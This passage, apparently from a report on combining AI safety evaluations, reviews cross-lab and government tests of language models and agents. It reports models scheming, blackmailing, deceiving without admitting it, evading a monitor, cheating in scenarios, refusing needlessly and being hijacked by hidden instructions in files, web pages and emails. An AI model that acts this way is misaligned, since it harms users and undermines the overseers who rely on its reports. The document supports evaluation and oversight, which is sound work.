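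Averaging probabilities also gives labs a reason to exaggerate. In the earlier example, where the labs report 10%, 10% and 60%, the third lab can raise the average from 27% to 40% by reporting 100% instead. Despite the drawback described earlier, the median gives that lab no reason to exaggerate, because it stays at 10% either way.

### Choosing the runs, or leaving

A single developer can also submit results selectively by repeating a test. Suppose a model's true harm rate is 1%, and its developer does a 400-run test five times and submits only the batch with the fewest harmful actions. On average, that batch will show a rate of 0.47%, just below the 0.5% limit, even though every log in it is genuine.

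Registering tests in advance makes this much harder. Before starting, the lab tells the assessor which model and test it will use, how many runs it will do and how it will grade them. To keep the plan private until later, it can publish a hash of the plan, which would reveal any change. The lab could still do secret trial runs first, but a lucky batch wouldn't help it, because the registered runs would be new. It could use the trial runs to pick an easy test, however, so the assessor should choose or at least approve the test. Sealed hardware can also keep a signed count of the runs done on it, so the assessor can tell if any batches are missing.

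An assessor can use spot checks to catch false grades. Suppose a lab submits 400 logs and has labelled five harmful runs as harmless. If the assessor regrades 40 logs at random, the chance of finding at least one of the five is 41%. The assessor would have to regrade 180 to raise that chance to 95%. Spot checks work better against widespread cheating than against a few hidden cases, but a few can change the verdict when harm is rare. The assessor could have a language model screen every log and ask people to check the suspicious ones.

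Even a 41% chance of detection can deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. A lab that only weighs gains against losses will stay honest if its loss from getting caught is more than about 1.4 times its gain from getting away with it. A mild public rebuke may not be a large enough penalty for a developer about to release a valuable model.

Finally, a developer with bad results may leave. In theory, this should backfire. Suppose five developers' models have harm rates of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8% and 2%, and the public assumes that each silent developer has the average rate of all the silent ones. That average starts at 0.7%, so the three safest have a reason to publish. The average for the other two is then 1.4%, so the developer at 0.8% publishes too, leaving only the worst silent. This process, which economists call unravelling, fails if a developer can blame its silence on trade secrets,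 user privacy or competition law. The arrangements described above make those excuses less convincing, because a developer can contribute its results without handing over its logs.

The scheme could also encourage labs to stay by showing the combined results only to contributors. Agri Stats had such a "give-to-get" policy, but Danks and colleagues explain that the settlement ended it by requiring the company to sell its reports to anyone, whether or not they supply data. A safety scheme would be on firmer legal ground if it published the combined results and gave each contributor extra detail only about its own model.

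## What have AI developers and governments combined so far?

They have pooled test results only a few times. More often they have exchanged access to models, or published separate conclusions side by side. The table lists the main cases:

| Case | What the parties shared | Who combined it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | Access to each other's models, and results before publication | Nobody |
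| US and UK institutes' test of OpenAI's o1, 2024 | Summary scores from separate tests | The two institutes, side by side |
| National institutes' test of agents, 2025 (fraud and data leaks) | Full logs, which institutes graded in different languages | Singapore's institute |
| National institutes' test of agents, 2025 (hacking) | Runs from three institutes | The institutes, in one statistical model |
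| Public competition to hijack agents | More than 250,000 attack attempts | Gray Swan, two government institutes and several developers |
| AI Safety Index | Experts' grades | The Future of Life Institute |
| Review of Anthropic's risk report, 2026 | A written argument and some private material | METR |

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models. They published separate reports on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) describes its own. Each lab also tested its own models for comparison, so both have results for the same six models: Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both labs relaxed some of the filters around their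 models so that the tests could run.

| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | A Claude-based agent improvises long conversations with the model | Fixed sets of prompts, and 13 scenarios for agents |
| Grading | Mostly by Claude models | Mostly by automatic graders, with some checks by people |
| Access to the other lab's written reasoning | No | Yes |
| Known source of unfairness | OpenAI's models had to use tools through a text format built for Claude | Testers had developed many of the attacks against OpenAI's own models |

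Anthropic's agent started from 250 short instructions, one of which was to pose as a financial adviser who wants to overcharge a client. It simulated the user and the environment, including files and tool outputs. Another copy of Claude scored each conversation for behaviours such as helping with misuse. The conversations didn't show which model was being graded unless the model named itself. Each reported score is an average over roughly 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

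Bowman and colleagues found none of the six models "egregiously misaligned", but all of them sometimes behaved badly. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most willing to help with harmful tasks, such as making bombs or spyware, often after a simple direct request. Every model except o3 was sometimes sycophantic, flattering users or going along with their mistaken beliefs. Overall, o3 did as well as the Claude models or better. But when Anthropic used a different agent, which chose its own tactics and investigated each model 50 times, o3 no longer did better than the Claude 4 models.

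OpenAI tested whether models follow their instructions under pressure, resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, make up facts, and scheme. For scheming, it put each model through 13 situations that tempt an agent to break a promise, fake a result or sabotage a test, and ran each situation 100 times. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest average scheming rates, while Opus 4 with reasoning on and o4-mini had higher ones. OpenAI also counted the situations in which a model never or rarely schemed, because a few extreme situations can dominate an average.

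### Where the two reports agree

The labs agree most clearly that o3 did well and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. Their agreement is fairly good evidence because they used different tests and graders. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* also reports that both labs found reasoning models resistant to jailbreaks. This is less certain for o4-mini, which resisted them well in OpenAI's tests but did worse than o3 and the Claude models in tests by Anthropic's main agent on several measures, including cooperation with misuse.

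The reports' differing results on refusals can both be right, because the labs tested different kinds of requests. Anthropic used requests that sound dangerous but mostly aren't, and found that o3 was the model most likely to refuse needlessly, in about 4% of conversations, compared with under 1% for Sonnet 4. OpenAI asked factual questions that the models had to answer without looking anything up, and found that the Claude models refused far more than o3, as much as 70% of the time in one kind of test. A verdict that one lab's models "refuse too much" would therefore depend on which requests the tester had in mind.

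The factual test also shows how much the choice of summary statistic matters. On one set of questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers, but o3 attempted many more. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 wrong, while another answers all 100 and gets 50 wrong. Both are right on half the questions they answer, but per question asked, the second model gives more than three times as many wrong answers and more than three times as many correct ones.

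### Why nobody could add up the scores

Neither lab tried to produce a common score, and both warned against exact comparisons, mainly because each knew its own models better and had built its tools around them. Bowman and colleagues found clear tool-use errors in about 6% of GPT-4o's and o3's conversations, which they attributed to their own text format. They also tested whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. The Claude models succeeded far more often, but most of the gap probably came from Anthropic's software, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns.

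In another of Anthropic's tests, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, but only after the researchers altered the scenario for those two models. Bowman and colleagues advise treating such results as proof that a behaviour can happen, not as a comparison of how misaligned the models are.

The tests were also hardest on the models that the testers had practised on. People had found some of OpenAI's prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then used the same prompts on the other models. Suppose two developers each have a model that falls for 5% of all possible attacks, but mostly different ones. If one developer collects 100 attacks that work on its own model, that model will fail all 100 and the other will fail about 5. If the second developer does the same with its own model and someone pools both sets, each model will fail about 52% of the time. The pooled data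 would correctly rank the models as equal, but the failure rate would be about ten times too high.

Grading errors also affected some models more than others, which no one could have discovered from the scores alone. After reading the transcripts of one test, OpenAI staff concluded that most of the Claude models' apparent disadvantage against o3 and o4-mini came from the automatic grader. In one case, the user was a landlord who wanted a polite way to keep out disabled and elderly tenants. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which explained how to screen tenants fairly and legally.

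The models' written reasoning created a similar problem. OpenAI found that o3 usually wrote in its reasoning that it was going to lie, whereas Opus 4 often deceived the user without saying so. A grader who looked only for admissions would therefore have caught o3 more often.

The labs exchanged results before publication to clear up misunderstandings, but each drew its own conclusions, so they merged neither data nor verdicts. The benefit was a second set of tests for each model. OpenAI wrote that more standardised testing software would make such exercises easier. Bowman and colleagues expected close coordination to remain a small part of their work because it takes so much organising. They thought that publishing tests for anyone to use would scale better.

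### Talks about another round

The joint tests didn't immediately become routine. iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly afterward, alleging that OpenAI had used Claude data for competitive purposes. It also reports that researchers at both companies still wanted to collaborate again.

A year later the companies were negotiating a more formal, legally binding agreement under which each would test the other's commercial models and keep none of the data (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*). They had not concluded it by late September 2026. A ban on keeping data would protect both companies' secrets, but if it covers transcripts, nobody could regrade them later, as OpenAI's staff did with the landlord's request.

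Google DeepMind has joined some of these efforts. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks by mid-September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* adds that they plan to set up a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. Common standards could remove some of the differences that made the 2025 scores hard to compare.

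### Governments start with separate tests

Governments have gone further towards merging data, though they also began by presenting separate results side by side. In December 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, based on tests they ran before the model's release. Each institute used its own tasks and compared o1 with older models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

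The two institutes got opposite results on hacking. The US institute found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public exercises, while the best older model solved 35%. On the British institute's apprentice-level exercises, o1 solved 36% and the best older model solved 46%. The institutes concluded that o1 was largely on par with the older models, apart from some extra ability in cryptography.

That conclusion seems reasonable. In the US test, o1 solved 18 of the 40 exercises (45%) and the older model solved 14 (35%). Because o1 solved every exercise that any older model did, the two models differed on four exercises, all in o1's favour. If they were equally able, four differences would all favour the same model one time in eight.

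Readers of the report could not have checked much more than this, because most of the British exercises were private. The British institute also chose not to publish its findings on biology, so the biology part of the joint assessment relies only on American tests.

### Nine institutes and one set of logs

The institutes have since worked through an international network, which ran joint exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the July 2025 exercise, which tested AI agents and involved institutes or offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The participants cared more about learning how to test agents than about the scores, and didn't name the models.

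Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information. The institutes put together 156 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, while others were innocent but led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction. Singapore ran two models on every task and sent the full logs to the other institutes, whose staff graded them by hand in languages they knew. Two other models graded every log as well. Singapore kept the models' grades off the main grading sheets so that they wouldn't influence the human graders, much as the FDA hid the drug companies' labels from its experts.

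This was a real merger of logs, with one organiser and one set of instructions. The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. But these pass rates are a poor measure of how often the agents caused harm, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or couldn't carry it out. In English, agents failed to complete around 30% of the innocent tasks.

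Weak agents could also look safe. The Canadian team found that agents were less likely to obey hidden instructions in Farsi than in English, but they also used the Farsi tools badly. When they started a harmful task, they often finished it in English but completed only part of it in Farsi. The team therefore expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. A harm rate that pooled the languages would hide this pattern.

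The institutes shared logs and instructions but didn't always count in the same way. The larger model's pass rate in English is 57.1% in the Canadian chapter and 60% in the French chapter. Seah and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the French chapter may exclude runs that graders marked as impossible to assess. A rate of 57.1% is 89 passes in 156 tasks, and leaving out eight such runs would raise it to 60%.

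The automatic graders were much less reliable. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. They were usually too lenient, such as by passing an agent that began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. But in Mandarin both were stricter than people, and they disagreed with people most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A lab that measured grader error only in English and applied the same correction to every language would get the results for the other languages wrong.

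Chance could also have affected the results considerably. Each model attempted each task only once, and for one model in one language, a pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

### One statistical model for three testers

The British institute led the hacking part of the exercise, in which the institutes pooled their runs in a single analysis. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two public tests, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). They first agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task with identical settings, to make sure their systems behaved alike. Each then changed one setting at a time, such as the tools available, the wording of the instructions or the temperature.

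They analysed all the variations together with HiBayES, the framework for hierarchical models. Their preferred version of the analysis grouped tasks within each test and used each AI model's results to partly inform the estimates for the other, but estimated the effect of each setting separately. The choice of test mattered most, with Cybench much harder than Intercode. Changing the instructions or removing a single tool made no clear difference. Raising the temperature lowered the success rate of one AI model, Model E, but not of the other, Model F.

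The summary at the end of the hacking chapter wrongly states that Model F got worse at higher temperatures and that Model E was largely unaffected. The statistical analysis and a separate chapter on temperature both found the reverse. An assessor who merged only the written conclusions would have copied this mistake, which anyone with the underlying results could spot immediately.

The institutes drew several practical lessons from the pooled runs:

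- **Attempts:** the uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so ten attempts added little. A single attempt would have been too few, because on about half of Intercode's tasks the same model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.
- **Budget:** doubling the amount of text that an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), produced almost no extra successes. Model E used up its budget in 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but mostly by repeating itself.
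- **Faults:** a search for error messages found possible technical problems in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode runs and 13% of Model E's. One task told agents to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

More capable agents might have worked around most of these faults, so the pooled success rates are probably too low. As with the airline test, pooling more runs wouldn't have fixed this. The search for error messages is rough and will have flagged some runs that failed for other reasons, but it at least shows which logs people should read.

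### Who controls the merged result?

Participants in a joint exercise don't all have equal influence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published records of all three joint exercises to see what each institute did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the 2025 exercise and graded the Kiswahili logs, but Singapore ran those tasks and set the rules for scoring them. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise, although they note that both may have preferred other work.

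This matters for the result as well as for fairness, because the people best able to notice the automatic graders' errors in Kiswahili had the least control over those graders. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the testing, including its scoring. A participant that could rerun the tests could also independently check the lead institute's work, which isn't possible from grading logs alone.

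The three exercises were still the only published ones when Adan and colleagues wrote in November 2026. That year the network turned to common methods instead. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a meeting in Seoul that coincided with the network's first guidance document, the guide to automated testing cited earlier. The Canadian institute also argued that testers should publish as much as possible about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous material, such as details of biological tests or successful attacks. If testers follow this advice, the results of later exercises should be easier to merge, even when the testers work separately.

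### A quarter of a million attacks

The largest merger of raw data comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material such as emails or websites. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) analysed the data with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives the main results.

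Participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded at least once against each. A yes-or-no verdict on whether anyone could hijack a model would therefore be the same for all 13. But the success rate of the attacks differed sharply between models, and capability alone did not explain the differences.

Because the researchers had the attacks, they could also try each one on other models. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was much less common. A developer can therefore treat an attack that beat a more resistant rival as a warning about its own model. Failure rates alone could not have revealed this pattern. The attack success rates need more careful interpretation, because participants chose which models to attack and how, and learned as they went. The rates measure what a determined crowd achieved, not how often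 an ordinary user would encounter a failure.

### Averaged grades, outside reviews and single testers

Some organisations ask experts to judge the companies instead of pooling test results. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, does this in its *AI Safety Index*. Its staff collect evidence about each company, mostly from public documents and a questionnaire, and a panel of independent experts grades the company in six areas. The institute then averages the grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+.

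Averaging is reasonable here because the experts all see the same evidence, but it lets strong areas make up for weak ones. On the usual American scale, where an A is worth 4 points, a B 3 and an F 0, a company with five Bs and one F averages 2.5, which is better than a C+. That average is misleading if the F is for having no plan to control a dangerous model. The grades also measure a company's policies and openness more than how often its models do harm.

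An outsider can instead examine one company's argument in detail. METR did this for part of Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR received some private material and objected that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that people tend to answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

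METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence, but by then it also had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field. METR rejected much of Anthropic's reasoning and supplied different evidence for the conclusion. Someone who merged the verdicts would record two votes for "very low" and might wrongly suppose that METR had confirmed Anthropic's reasoning. METR's evidence makes the conclusion more credible than a simple endorsement would have, but its objections to the reasoning are a bad sign for the next report that relies on a similar survey.

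METR has also carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

Such reviewers are now getting closer to the raw evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR would publish its assessments, with reasons. The logs stay inside the company. This could work well for a single developer, but it doesn't by itself make verdicts on different developers comparable.

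The simplest way to get comparable results is for one tester to run every model. Gray Swan does this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, which covers the 25 cheating scenarios mentioned earlier. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Because every model was tested on the same scenarios under the same rules, differences this large are very unlikely to come from the testing method.

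Smaller differences are less reliable because the tester's software can distort them, as Anthropic found in 2025 when its software made OpenAI's models look clumsier than they were. A single tester's mistake also affects every score, and there are no other results to expose it. The level of the scores also depends on the scenarios, as the gap between Gray Swan's and the Center for AI Safety's results for one Claude model showed. A single tester can therefore determine which model cheats more on a set of tasks much better than it can determine how often a model cheats.

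### Logs or conclusions: what the rules require

All of these exercises were voluntary. Existing rules mostly require each developer to report its conclusions about its own models, although the EU also asks for a small part of the evidence.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. In it, they explain why they consider the risks acceptable, describe their test results and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

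Five samples are enough to see what a test looks like and whether the grading seems sensible, but too few to confirm a low harm rate. If a model does something harmful in 1% of runs, five random runs have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful one. To check a count such as 4 harmful runs in 400, the AI Office would have to use its right to ask for more samples.

The code also lets developers reuse evidence. A developer can do less new testing if it can show that a new model is at least as safe as one that has already been fully assessed. It has to know the older model well, which is easy if it built that model but hard if a rival did. In effect, the developer pools the two models' data on the assumption that their harm rates are about the same. A hierarchical statistical model would allow the rates to differ, which would be sensible when a developer has changed how it trains its models.

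California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, along with the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law doesn't require them to hand over logs or item-level results. From 2027, the office must also publish a yearly report that combines the serious safety incidents it has learned about, without naming the companies. Leaving out the names protects confidentiality, but outsiders won't be able to tell whether two incidents involved the same model.

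Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Reuters reported in December 2026 that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Some auditors may therefore start work before they know what standards to check against.

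Researchers told NPR that evaluators have no uniform set of rules, depend on the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. If each company picks its own auditor, and each auditor picks its own tests and thresholds, the government could end up with six verdicts that are no easier to compare than the labs' own. It could avoid this by requiring the auditors to run some of the same tests and report the counts.
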